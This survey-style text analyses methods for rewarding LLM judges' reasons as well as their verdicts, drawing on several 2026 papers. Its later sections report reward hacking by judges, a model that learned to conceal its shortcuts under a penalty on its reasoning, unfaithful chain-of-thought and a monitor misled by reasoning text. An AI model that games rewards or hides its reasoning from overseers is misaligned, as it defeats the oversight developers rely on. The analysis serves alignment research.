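A meta-verifier that reads written explanations is another language model, with its own cost and its own weaknesses to exploit. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniVerifier-M1*, looked for errors that a simple rule could check. Their verifier decides whether an image matches the prompt that described it. If it answers "false", it must also identify what is wrong, and the team compared two ways of doing so:

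- The verifier writes an explanation, and a 4-billion-parameter language model decides whether it means the same as a reference explanation.
- The verifier draws a box around the faulty region, which earns the reward if it overlaps the reference box by enough.

They knew where the errors were because they had created most of them on purpose, by changing the prompt or removing an object from the image.

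| Training | 7B verifier | 8B verifier | Time to compute one reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 65.4% | |
| Written explanations | 66.2% | 67.0% | 20.2 ms |
| Boxes | 66.1% | 67.1% | 0.021 ms |

The result is a tie on accuracy, though Zhang and colleagues present it as a win for boxes. Boxes did cut the time per training step by about a fifth and use less memory, and the rule that scores them cannot be gamed through wording. But a box shows only where the error is. A verifier that marks the right dog because it thinks the colour is wrong, when the actual error is the dog's size, still earns the reward. The comparison also lacks an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on the same images for its verdict alone, so it does not show how much either kind of explanation contributed.

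When the explanation's reward is multiplied by the verdict's, as in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a verifier that wrongly accepts a faulty image learns nothing about where the fault was. To test the effect of this multiplication, Zhang and colleagues separated the two tasks in a second experiment. They used every image to train the verdict and added a second copy of each faulty image, on which they rewarded the verifier only for locating the error.

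Separate rewards raised the accuracy of verdicts only slightly, from 66.1% to 66.8% for the smaller verifier and from 67.1% to 68.0% for the larger one. They helped much more with locating errors. On 200 real photographs with known faults, the smaller verifier's success rate rose from 49.5% to 67.0% and the larger one's from 60.5% to 72.5%. The advantage in verdict accuracy remained when the batches were of equal size.

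Separating the two tasks removes the main protection of the multiplied reward, because a correct "false" on the images used to train the verdict again earns the full reward whatever the verifier's reason for it. Zhang and colleagues tested verdicts and error location on separate sets of images, so their results do not show how often a correct verdict came with the wrong region. A developer could keep the multiplied reward and add the location task, which would teach the verifier to find errors without rewarding unsupported verdicts.

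## RationaleRM: matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

A meta-verifier can check whether a proof contains the error that a judge reports. Reasons for preferring one piece of writing to another are harder to check, because two readers can agree that an advertisement uses hashtags but disagree about whether that matters. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (February 2026) compares a judge's reasons with the ones people gave for the same choice. Wang and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team and two universities, released the work as RationaleRM.

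### Splitting explanations into single reasons

The human reasons come from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of more than 40,000 samples in which annotators compared two answers. Their written explanations often mix several points with general remarks, so Wang and colleagues had GPT-5 split them into single reasons. They told it to keep only specific faults that the evaluation supported, merge duplicates, and drop vague or conflicting statements. The team read 93 of the results and found that they reflected the original explanations.

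The HelpSteer3-Atomic benchmark has 1,000 comparisons, with 250 each from code, science and engineering, multilingual tasks, and general requests. It includes only comparisons with three to seven human reasons, and the average is 4.4.

A judge taking the test lists five reasons in order of importance and then gives its verdict. Another language model rates from 0 to 1 how fully the judge's reasons cover each human reason. The scoring pairs up the two lists to get the highest total, using each reason at most once, so that a broad complaint such as "A ignores the instructions" can't count several times. The resulting score is called rationale consistency:

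rationale consistency = total rating of the matched pairs ÷ number of human reasons

The benchmark score is the average over all comparisons. Replacing Qwen3 Plus, the model that does the matching, with DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed the scores (R² = 0.98), although the two models may make the same mistakes.

### The same verdict for different reasons

One request in the dataset asks for advertisements for a product called Tips, with the message "play your game in advance to relieve stress" and a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four ads with hashtags. Answer B offers three short ads with emojis, under a heading that promises fewer than 100 characters. The annotators preferred B, and so did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3. Their reasons matched the human ones as follows:

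| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | missed | matched |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit an ad | missed | missed |
| A exceeds the limit of 100 characters | missed | matched |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | missed | matched |

o3-mini liked B's heading, its emojis and the label on each ad. It complained that A did not mention the character count, but it did not count the characters. With hashtags included, three of A's four ads are too long. Both models score 1 for the verdict, but o3-mini scores 0 for its reasons and o3 scores 0.75.

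Wang and colleagues call right verdicts reached for wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually means that a model has goals of its own and behaves well in training so that its developers will not change them. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini had such a plan, so "spurious correctness" is a more accurate name for what it did.

Accuracy on HelpSteer3-Atomic was between 76% and 82% for most of the 19 models, a narrow range for a test of 1,000 comparisons. Rationale consistency ranged from about 0.2 to 0.4 and separated the models more clearly. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower.

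Wang and colleagues take the top score of about 0.4 as a sign that the best models still have much room to improve. This is hard to judge without knowing how people would score. Several annotators explained each choice, so one could score each person's reasons against the others'. If people also matched only 40% of each other's reasons, the best models would already be at human level on this measure.

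### Computing the reward

For training, Wang and colleagues replace rationale consistency with average precision, a measure from research on search engines that also depends on the order of the list. The precision at a position is the share of reasons up to that point that match a human reason. The reward adds up the precision at every matched position, divides by the number of human reasons, and multiplies by the verdict:

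reward = (sum of precisions at matched positions ÷ number of human reasons) × verdict

The verdict counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

The paper's appendix includes a list that a judge wrote after this training. The request was for a fighting-game character's moves. Annotators had found three faults in answer B: it got the name of the setting wrong, formatted its lists inconsistently and omitted a section on unique abilities.

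| Position | Judge's reason | Matches a human reason? | Precision | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B lacks the section on unique abilities | yes | 1/1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | B writes "novelists" for "movelist" | no | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | B's lists are inconsistent | yes | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| 4 | B misspells the character's name | no | 2/4 | 0 |
| 5 | B writes "streets of anger" for "streets of rage" | yes | 3/5 | 0.60 |

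The contributions add up to 2.27, and dividing by three gives 0.76. That is the reward if the verdict is right.

The judge found every fault on the human list, so its rationale consistency is 1. It lost 0.24 of the reward because it also reported two real spelling mistakes that no annotator listed. A valid reason missing from the human list never raises the reward, and lowers it if it comes before a matched reason. An invented fault in the same position would lower the reward by the same amount, but DeepSeek's meta-verifier penalises only the invented fault.

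Wang and colleagues set no limit on the length of the list during training, and reasons after the last match do not lower the reward, so a judge can only gain by adding guesses at the end. The evaluation limits the list to five reasons, which prevents such guesses from inflating the judge's consistency score.

Multiplication also means a right verdict with no matched reasons earns 0, the same as a wrong verdict. This is harsh on a judge that reaches the right verdict for a good reason the annotators overlooked.

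### Better verdicts on other benchmarks

Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train each of two Qwen3 models, with 14 and 30 billion parameters, once with this reward and once with a reward for the verdict alone. They kept the rest of the training the same.

| Judge | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Verdict only | 83.6 | 70.0 | 76.8 |
| 14B | Reasons × verdict | 86.7 | 79.1 | 82.9 |
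| 30B | Verdict only | 84.9 | 75.7 | 80.3 |
| 30B | Reasons × verdict | 87.1 | 82.0 | 84.6 |

The judges gained 9.1 and 6.3 points on JudgeBench, and 3.1 and 2.2 points on RM-Bench. J1's two equivalent runs differed by almost three points on each benchmark, so the JudgeBench gains are probably real, but the RM-Bench gains are less certain.

During training, judges trained with the two rewards had almost the same accuracy on verdicts, but they differed on the other benchmarks. We would expect this if the judge trained only on verdicts had learned shortcuts that did not transfer.

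The experiment does not show how much of the gain comes from the content of the human reasons. Some of it may arise because a reward for reasons still varies when every verdict in a group is right, whereas an outcome-only reward is then constant and gives GRPO no training signal. A third run could test this by rewarding the judge for specific, well-supported reasons without comparing them with a human list. If that judge did as well, developers could avoid paying for human explanations.

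### Training a model against each judge

Wang and colleagues then used the two 30-billion-parameter judges as the source of reward for training a model of the same size to answer requests. They tested it on Arena Hard v2, which has a set of difficult prompts and a set of creative writing tasks:

| Model | Hard prompts | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.6% | 41.1% |
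| Trained against the verdict-only judge | 19.1% | 62.0% |
| Trained against the judge rewarded for reasons | 21.2% | 69.1% |

The seven-point lead on creative writing is well outside the reported margins of error, which are under two points. On hard prompts, the lead is 2.1 points and the margins overlap, so it could be due to chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing requests often contain requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge doesn't check.

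### How reasons decay when only the verdict counts

Training on verdicts alone made the judge's reasons less like human ones. Wang and colleagues measured rationale consistency on HelpSteer3-Atomic and on 207 creative-writing comparisons from a different group of annotators:

| Judge | HelpSteer3-Atomic | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Verdict only | 0.211 | 0.168 |
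| Reasons × verdict | 0.372 | 0.253 |

A smaller Qwen model did the matching during training, but DeepSeek-R1 did it for this test, so the judge had not simply learned to exploit the quirks of one matching model.

The judge gained 12 points on HelpSteer3-Atomic, but the benchmark's reasons come from the same dataset as the training data, so some of the gain may come from learning which kinds of fault those annotators tend to list. On creative writing, the judge improved by only 1.4 points over the untrained model, too little to be sure of with 207 comparisons. Its 8.5-point lead over the verdict-only judge is much clearer. On unfamiliar material, the reward for reasons therefore mainly prevented the decline that verdict-only training would have caused.

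DeepSeek-R1 also labelled the flaws in each reason. One-sided praise, which commends one answer without comparing it with the other, rose from 18% to 62% of reasons under verdict-only training. Reasons about style alone and claims that nobody could check against the answers also became more common. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge often picked a winner first and then praised it.

With the reward for reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05%. This is partly because the team told GPT-5 to keep only faults when preparing the human reasons, so the judge's praise had almost none to match.

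The measure can also miss a comparison that a judge made but did not spell out. In the fighting-game example, the verdict-only judge noted that A included all the required sections, which implies that B lacked one. Its rationale consistency was still 0, although it had also spotted the misspelled name in B. Some of the measured decay may therefore be a change in how the judge phrases its reasons. But the verdict-only judge was also less accurate on other benchmarks than the judge rewarded for reasons, which suggests that phrasing is not the whole explanation.

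### Rewarding the reasons alone

Wang and colleagues also tried removing the verdict from the reward. The judge then gave verdicts that contradicted its own reasons, because the verdict no longer affected the reward.

Adding the two rewards instead of multiplying them caused a milder form of the same problem. In the version published in July 2026, Wang and colleagues report that the verdict and the reasons were inconsistent in 16.5% of judgments when the rewards were added and 0.9% when they were multiplied. Some additive versions still improved benchmark scores.

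A likely explanation is that GRPO gives a whole judgment a single advantage. Suppose all four judgments of a pair give the wrong verdict, but one lists good reasons for choosing the other answer. If the rewards are added, that judgment gets the highest reward in its group, so the update makes both its good reasons and its contradictory verdict more likely. If the rewards are multiplied, all four get 0 and the group has no effect.

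### RM-NLHF: a looser match

Another Alibaba team had published a similar method, RM-NLHF, a month earlier in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It also compares a judge's explanation with a human one, but only on the core arguments, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice by themselves. If the human explanation identifies a fatal error, the method ignores everything else in that explanation.

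A language model estimates the overlap between the two explanations as an F1 score, and the judge earns a bonus if the score is above 0.5:

reward = 1 + λ × bonus for a right verdict, and 0 for a wrong one

The bonus is 1 or 0, and λ, which is at most 1, sets its weight. An output with an invalid format receives −1. RM-NLHF still gives 1 to a judge that reaches the right verdict for an unlisted reason, whereas RationaleRM's reward would give it 0. The drawbacks are that RM-NLHF also rewards right verdicts with bad reasons, and that its cut-off gives a fair match the same bonus as an excellent one.

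The team chose this comparison after a small test on 49 explanations that they had labelled as sound or unsound. GPT-5-mini agreed with the labels 49% of the time when asked directly whether an explanation was sound, and 86% of the time when it compared the explanation's core arguments with those of a human explanation. Agreement rose from 73% to 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model.

The judge still learned to exploit the reward. An early version used recall (the share of human arguments that the judge covered), and the judge learned to list far too many points. Average precision has a similar weakness, since extra reasons at the end of the list don't lower the score. F1 counts unmatched points against the judge, but in long runs the judge began repeating identical criticisms, and its verdicts got worse. Wang, Wang and colleagues then had the matching model check for repetition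 first.

Most preference datasets contain no human explanations. RM-NLHF therefore trains a second model, MetaRM, on the pairs that have them to predict the reward, and uses its predictions for the rest. MetaRM has to keep learning as the judge changes, because a fixed version became less accurate during training. Rewarding explanations only where human ones existed, and verdicts alone elsewhere, did worse than rewarding verdicts alone throughout.

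In the main ablation, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6 over seven benchmarks without the reward for explanations. The paper reports an average of 64.8 with the reward, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4, so the gain is 1.9 points instead of 3.2. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks. The team also trained a model against each judge and compared the models on Arena Hard v2. Averaged over four independent judges, the model trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%. Its replies were shorter, so the judges were not simply favouring length.

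### A later comparison found no gain in accuracy

In October 2026, a third group tested both rewards on other models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, used 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 had human explanations. These are the average scores on seven benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen3, 4B | Gemma 3, 12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
| GRPO, verdict only | 65.93 | 67.44 |
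| GRPO, RationaleRM's reward | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| GRPO, RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

Neither reward clearly beat training on verdicts alone. RationaleRM nearly matched the verdict-only judge with a fifth of the data. Its reward needs human reasons, and only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs had them. Training a verdict-only judge on the same 12,000 pairs would show whether the human reasons made up for the missing data or the other 48,000 pairs added little. RM-NLHF used all 60,000 pairs, so a smaller dataset doesn't explain its result.

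The seven-point advantage in training other models did not reappear either. On the creative-writing part of Arena Hard v2, a model trained against the judge with RationaleRM's reward scored 18.9, compared with 19.2 for a model trained against the verdict-only judge and 19.7 for one trained against RM-NLHF. These runs used a smaller model and different evaluation settings from the original experiment, so the scores cannot be compared across the two papers, but the differences between judges within each paper can.

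Li and colleagues designed EnGRICH to make better use of a limited number of human explanations. One model learns from them to write a short list of points that a good judgment should cover. Another checks whether the judge covered each point correctly, missed it or got it wrong. The judge's reward is 1 for a right verdict plus up to 0.5 for covering the points. If all eight judgments of a pair are wrong, the judge is given the points that one of them missed and judges the pair again, without access to the right answer.

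In the ablation, removing the reward for covering the points lowered the average score by 2.3 points for Qwen and 2.2 for Gemma. The share of correct verdicts with poorly matched explanations rose from 28% to 34% for Qwen and from 17% to 26% for Gemma.

However, these gains did not come from the human explanations alone. While the judge trains, EnGRICH also keeps training the model that writes the points, rewarding it when judgments with right verdicts cover more of its points than judgments with wrong ones. When Li and colleagues froze that model after it had learned from the human explanations, the judges averaged 66.2 and 66.7, about the same as training on verdicts alone for Qwen and slightly worse for Gemma.

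## R-Align and DECERT: checking a judge's reasons with another model

Two judges can pick the right answer about equally often and still have opposite effects on a model trained against them. Lai, Huang and colleagues reported such a case in *R-Align* (February 2026). They compared RRM-32B, a specialised judge with 32 billion parameters, with Qwen3-14B, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a judge. The two scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks. Lai and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model against each judge. The model's reward kept rising in both runs. Its scores on separate tests of mathematics, science, coding and general requests kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge but collapsed with RRM-32B.

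### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

The two judges differed in the quality of their reasons. Lai and colleagues measured spurious correctness as a share of the right verdicts:

spurious correctness = right verdicts whose reasons fail a check ÷ all right verdicts

| | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% |
| Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
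| Spurious correctness, RRM-32B | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |
| Spurious correctness, Qwen3-14B | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B was therefore right for an accepted reason in 30.6% of comparisons, and Qwen3-14B in 44.5%.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the problem with the example of a user whose presentation went terribly. Answer A offers sympathy and a bulleted list of ways to recover, while answer B mentions the amygdala and recommends more practice. A judge prefers A because bullet points are easy to scan, but the reason given in the reference explanation is A's empathy. A model trained against this judge can earn more reward by adding bullet points without making its advice kinder.

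This would explain the collapse, but the two judges also differ in size, starting model and training. The starting model may matter a lot. Two other 32-billion-parameter judges, trained with the same method from different starting models, had spurious correctness of 32.9% and 50.7% on HelpSteer3.

The check is also strict. A judge fails it by missing the decisive fault, describing it vaguely, or inventing a fault, so the 59.0% does not mean that RRM-32B guessed that often.

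### R-Align's reward

R-Align needs a reference explanation for every training pair, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote these explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged the comments of several annotators into one explanation. The other datasets record only which answer won, so Gemini received that label and explained why the winner was better.

During training, a checking model reads the reference, picks out the factors that decided the comparison, and looks for them in the judge's rationale. The reward is:

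- 1 if the verdict is right and the reasons match the reference
- 0 otherwise

RationaleRM's rationale consistency gives partial credit for each matched reason, whereas this check is pass or fail. A judge can improve its chances of passing by listing extra faults, as it can with RationaleRM's reward, but here the faults must be real.

Lai and colleagues trained judges of 8 and 14 billion parameters with this reward and, for comparison, with a reward for the verdict alone. They used PPO, the older reinforcement learning method from which GRPO derives, and kept the other settings the same. The results on HelpSteer3 were:

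| Judge | Training | Verdict accuracy | Spurious correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 72.9% | 45.8% |
| 8B | Verdict only | 72.9% | 44.6% |
| 8B | R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% |
| 14B | None | 74.1% | 40.0% |
| 14B | Verdict only | 75.5% | 46.9% |
| 14B | R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% |

Training the larger judge on verdicts alone made its verdicts slightly better and its reasons worse. R-Align cut spurious correctness by more than a third compared with verdict-only training, while the two methods differed in accuracy by only 0.8 points.

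The decline under verdict-only training was much weaker in the smaller judge. Its rate of spurious correctness fell by about a point on HelpSteer3 and rose by one to two points on the other two benchmarks, where the larger judge's rate rose by about nine points each.

### Models trained against the R-Align judges

Lai and colleagues used each judge to train Qwen3-8B. The judge compared every new reply with a fixed reply from another model, and the new reply earned +1 if the judge preferred it and −1 otherwise. Replies that were much too long also earned −1. The team tested the resulting models on eight benchmarks. WildBench and Arena-Hard v2 appear separately here because language models grade the replies on both:

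| Judge used in training | WildBench | Arena-Hard v2 | Average of the other six | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.8 | 26.5 | 55.3 | 53.9 |
| 8B, untrained | 79.4 | 46.6 | 56.5 | 58.1 |
| 8B, verdict only | 84.3 | 53.1 | 53.9 | 57.6 |
| 8B, R-Align | 89.2 | 59.5 | 54.8 | 59.7 |
| 14B, untrained | 83.7 | 51.0 | 56.4 | 59.1 |
| 14B, verdict only | 88.1 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 59.4 |
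| 14B, R-Align | 92.6 | 60.2 | 56.8 | 61.7 |

Models trained against R-Align's judges scored 2.1 and 2.3 points higher on average than those trained against verdict-only judges. Most of that lead comes from WildBench and Arena-Hard, so some of it may reflect closer agreement with how language models rate answers. On the other six benchmarks, R-Align mainly regained points that verdict-only training had lost. The model trained against the untrained 8-billion-parameter judge still scored higher on those six than the one trained against the R-Align version of that judge.

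Training against a judge with less spurious correctness did not always produce a better model. The 14-billion-parameter judge trained on verdicts gave worse reasons than its untrained version on all three benchmarks, yet the model trained against it averaged 59.4, compared with 59.1 for the model trained against the untrained version.

Lai and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy barely predicts how useful it will be in training. Across their judges, a model's average score correlated at only 0.22 to 0.38 with the judge's accuracy, but at 0.92 to 0.96 with the share of comparisons that the judge got right for an accepted reason.

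These correlations rest on about seven judges, and RRM-32B strongly affects them because it combined ordinary accuracy with the worst result in training. Without it, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for accuracy with accepted reasons. Checking the reasons still predicts better, but accuracy alone is also a useful predictor.

### One model wrote the references and graded the matches

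Gemini 3 Pro also did the matching in the evaluation. When it served as a judge, it had the lowest spurious correctness of any model tested, between 1.6% and 5.6%. GPT-5 with reasoning turned on had between 3.4% and 11.7%. Gemini's explanations may be better, but Gemini was also comparing them with references it had written.

The references for PPE Preference are especially doubtful. When Gemini was used as a judge, its choices matched only 62.7% of that benchmark's labels, so for more than a third of the pairs it had to justify a choice that differed from its own. Those justifications may have little to do with why people preferred the answer.

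Lai and colleagues accept that a comparison can have several valid explanations, but they say the decisive reasons seem fairly objective because strong models from other companies also matched the references most of the time. The models could also have agreed because similar training led them to explain their judgments in similar ways. References written by humans for the same pairs would help to distinguish these possibilities.

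The human validation covered only 53 judgments, all cases in which Qwen3-14B had given the right verdict on HelpSteer3. People repeated the matching, and Gemini's decisions had an F1 of 0.90 against theirs. If F1 here measures how well the checker recognises good reasons, and 40% of the reasons were bad, a checker that accepted everything would score about 0.75. The people compared each rationale with Gemini's reference, so they did not test the reference itself.

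GPT-OSS-120B did the matching during training, so the judges are less likely to have learned to exploit quirks in Gemini's grading. But Gemini wrote the references for both training and evaluation, so some of the fall in spurious correctness may come from judges learning to emphasize the same points as Gemini's references. The verdict-only judges were not trained on these references. Fine-tuning another judge to imitate Gemini's explanations would show how much of R-Align's advantage comes from learning from a stronger model.

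### DECERT: scoring reasons without a reference explanation

*Judging the Justification* (Sun, Bai and colleagues, October 2026) introduced DECERT, which scores a rationale without comparing it with another explanation. The judge compares the answers criterion by criterion, and DECERT gives the judge's rationale three scores between 0 and 1.

Soundness measures whether the judge's claims are true and its conclusions follow from them. A language model checks each observation against the answers. A conclusion can score no higher than the weakest claim it depends on.

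A rationale can be sound and still omit important issues, so DECERT also scores coverage. GPT-4o-mini reads the request and both answers, but not the rationale, and lists up to six important issues with weights from 1 to 3. Coverage is the weighted share of these issues that the rationale addresses with sound claims. One general remark cannot count for several issues.

The last score, decision support, measures whether the reasons are enough to justify the verdict. Each criterion has a weight, and the weights add up to 1:

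B = weight of criteria settled for the chosen answer − weight of criteria settled against it or left open

decision support = (1 + B) ÷ 2

For technical questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose a rationale shows that A is better on correctness and instructions but does not mention the other two criteria. B is then 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and the support for choosing A is 0.65. If the rationale adds that the answers tie on completeness and clarity, those criteria no longer count against A, and the support rises to 0.825. The prompt allows the judge to skip criteria on which the answers do not differ, but the scoring favours mentioning every criterion.

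DECERT combines the scores with a geometric mean:

quality = (soundness × coverage × decision support)^(1/3)

A rationale that scores 1, 1 and 0 therefore gets 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.67.

### Two rationales for one right verdict

In one training example, the question is how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A divides by the speed of light and gets 6.62 hours. Answer B converts seconds to hours incorrectly and gets about five minutes. Two sampled judgments both prefer A, but only one identifies the conversion error. The other accepts five minutes as correct and prefers A mainly for its presentation and its use of the standard rounded speed of light.

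| Rationale | Soundness | Coverage | Decision support | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the conversion error | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 |
| Accepts five minutes as correct | 0.232 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.488 |

The bad rationale gets perfect decision support, which is surprising because that score is meant to count only verified conclusions. Its soundness of 0.232 means that at least one criterion's conclusion scored 0.232 or lower, yet full support requires every criterion to count in A's favour. The cut-off for a verified conclusion must therefore be very lenient, so most false claims have to be caught through the soundness score.

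Sun and colleagues turn the scores into training pairs. For each comparison, they sample three judgments from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, they pair the best right judgment with the worst wrong one. If all eight verdicts are right, they pair the highest-quality judgment with the lowest-quality one, provided their scores differ by more than 0.25. They discard the comparison if all eight are wrong.

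The judge is first fine-tuned on the best judgments, then trained on about 8,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the rejected text. About 3,000 of the pairs come from comparisons in which every verdict was right. Outcome-only GRPO would learn nothing from those comparisons.

### DECERT against outcome-only training

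Sun and colleagues trained two 8-billion-parameter models with DECERT and compared them with versions trained on data selected only by verdict:

| Judge | Training | RM-Bench accuracy | JudgeBench, right in both orders | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Outcome only | 63.3 | 39.1 | 51.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | DECERT | 67.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| Qwen3 | Outcome only | 73.5 | 48.3 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3 | DECERT | 76.2 | 52.0 | 64.1 |

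The four gains on the individual benchmarks range from 2.7 to 3.7 points. J1's two equivalent runs differed by almost as much on the same benchmarks, so any one of these gains could be mostly chance, but all four are in the same direction.

The gains may not come entirely from better reasons. Verdicts alone cannot rank judgments that are all correct, so the outcome-only judges probably learned from fewer pairs. If GPT-4o's rationales tend to score higher than Qwen's, the pairs also teach the judge to write like a stronger model. Limiting the pairs to Qwen's own judgments would remove that advantage.

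DECERT contains no term for the order of the answers, but its judges became more consistent. On HelpSteer3, position-consistent accuracy rose by 14.8 points for Llama and 9.3 for Qwen over the untrained models. However, J4R's experiments showed that ordinary training on verdicts also improves consistency, so outcome-only training is a fairer baseline. On RM-Bench, adding the pairs of right verdicts to Llama's outcome-only training raised position-consistent accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9%.

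That result depended on how DECERT combined its scores. With an ordinary average instead of a geometric mean, Llama reached only 43.0%, less than with outcome-only training. Yet the two methods were almost equally good at detecting flaws that the team had inserted into rationales, differing by two to five points. Repeated training runs would show whether the geometric mean reliably adds ten points.

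### What the checking models miss

DECERT detects missing issues less reliably than invented evidence or reversed verdicts. When the team inserted flaws into rationales, DECERT's combined score dropped for 89.5% of those with invented evidence and 92.0% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67.4% of those with a key issue removed. It also dropped for about a fifth of rationales after the team added true but irrelevant details.

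The list of important issues is a likely cause of the missed omissions. On 500 comparisons annotated by people, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of the issues the annotators listed, and 32% of the issues it reported matched theirs. GPT-4o found hardly any more. DECERT avoids reference explanations, but this list is a kind of reference, and the judge learns to discuss the issues that GPT-4o-mini lists as important.

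Some evidence suggests that the rationales improved in ways other than satisfying the checker. They matched human reasons more closely on RationaleRM's benchmark, even though DECERT had not used human explanations in training. The share of conclusions that did not follow from the stated reasons also fell from 21.5% to 3.3%.

### Whether the stated reasons decide the verdict

R-Align and DECERT check the text of a rationale, which may not reveal how the judge reached its verdict. A judge could, for example, always pick the longer answer and then look for a real fault in the shorter one. When the longer answer is better, the judge's rationale can pass both checks. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not establish that the rationales reflect how the model actually decides.

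The DECERT paper tests whether a judge's reasons depend on the answers by editing one answer in each of 1,000 pairs to change an important issue, then asking for a new judgment. DECERT raised the share of rationales that reflected the edit from 64.5% to 88.9% for Llama and from 87.2% to 93.4% for Qwen. This makes it unlikely that the judges were giving stock reasons, but a judge that chose answers by length could still update its rationale to reflect the edit.

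A more direct test changes information that should not affect the judgement. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare a summary from a language model with one from an older program. They kept the texts fixed and showed true source labels, swapped labels, meaningless badges or no labels. A judge that relies on the texts should give the same verdict and reasons each time, but the labels and badges substantially influenced the judges. Tapwal and colleagues also measured how far explanations moved towards a false label when the verdict stayed the same, which a test of verdicts alone would miss.

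Their remedy is to have the judge write notes on each criterion, with quotations, before it states a preference. The judge must then score the answers from those notes alone, without changing them. This made the judges much less sensitive to the labels. The method also gives the written reasons a definite role in the verdict, although a judge could still choose its notes to suit a preference it has already formed.

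### A penalty that hid shortcuts

A training accident at Google shows how pressure on written reasons can make them less informative. In a small run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

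Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts it took, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common, while mentioned ones fell by only a tenth.

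The result applies only partly to judges. Google's penalty discouraged a model from admitting a shortcut, but the model could still earn reward by taking it. R-Align and DECERT reward a judge for naming a real fault, and the judge usually has to examine the answers to find one. Examining them can improve the verdict, especially if the judge writes its reasons first. If only the wording of the reasons had changed, it would be hard to explain why DECERT's judges gave better verdicts and why training against R-Align's judges produced better models.

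But a judge that still relies on a shortcut has a similar incentive not to mention it. The judge in the presentation example gave A's bullet points as its reason for preferring A, which a developer could notice and correct. Under R-Align, the judge earns no reward for that rationale. If it keeps choosing answers by their bullet points but learns to write about empathy, it earns the full reward, and its rationale no longer alerts the developer to the shortcut.

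### Training the visible rationale and leaving hidden reasoning alone

Many current models reason at length in hidden text before they reply. A developer can therefore reward the visible rationale but not the hidden reasoning. The judge still learns to give users specific, accurate reasons, and the developer can read the hidden text for signs that the verdict rested on different ones.

Google's report offers some support for this approach. In a comparable run where the reward no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*).

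Keeping hidden reasoning out of the reward does not protect it completely, because a reward for the whole output also reinforces the hidden text before the visible rationale. If that text contains a plan to find a fault that the checker will accept, and the plan works, the judge becomes more likely to make such plans. Google's second run suggests that this indirect pressure may be weak in practice, but that run did not involve a judge rewarded for its reasons.

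Hidden reasoning is also an incomplete record. Anthropic researchers put hints to the answer into test questions for *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). These figures may overstate the problem. Exame also reports that, in July 2026, Zaman and Srivastava showed a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. By other measures, more than half of some models' supposedly unfaithful explanations counted as faithful.

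Reading more of a model's reasoning can mislead the model that checks it. In a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute, described by Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it read only the record of actions and 51% when it also read the full reasoning. The cause is unknown, but plausible explanations in the reasoning may have made the violations look acceptable. A judge's rationale could persuade a model that checks it in the same way.

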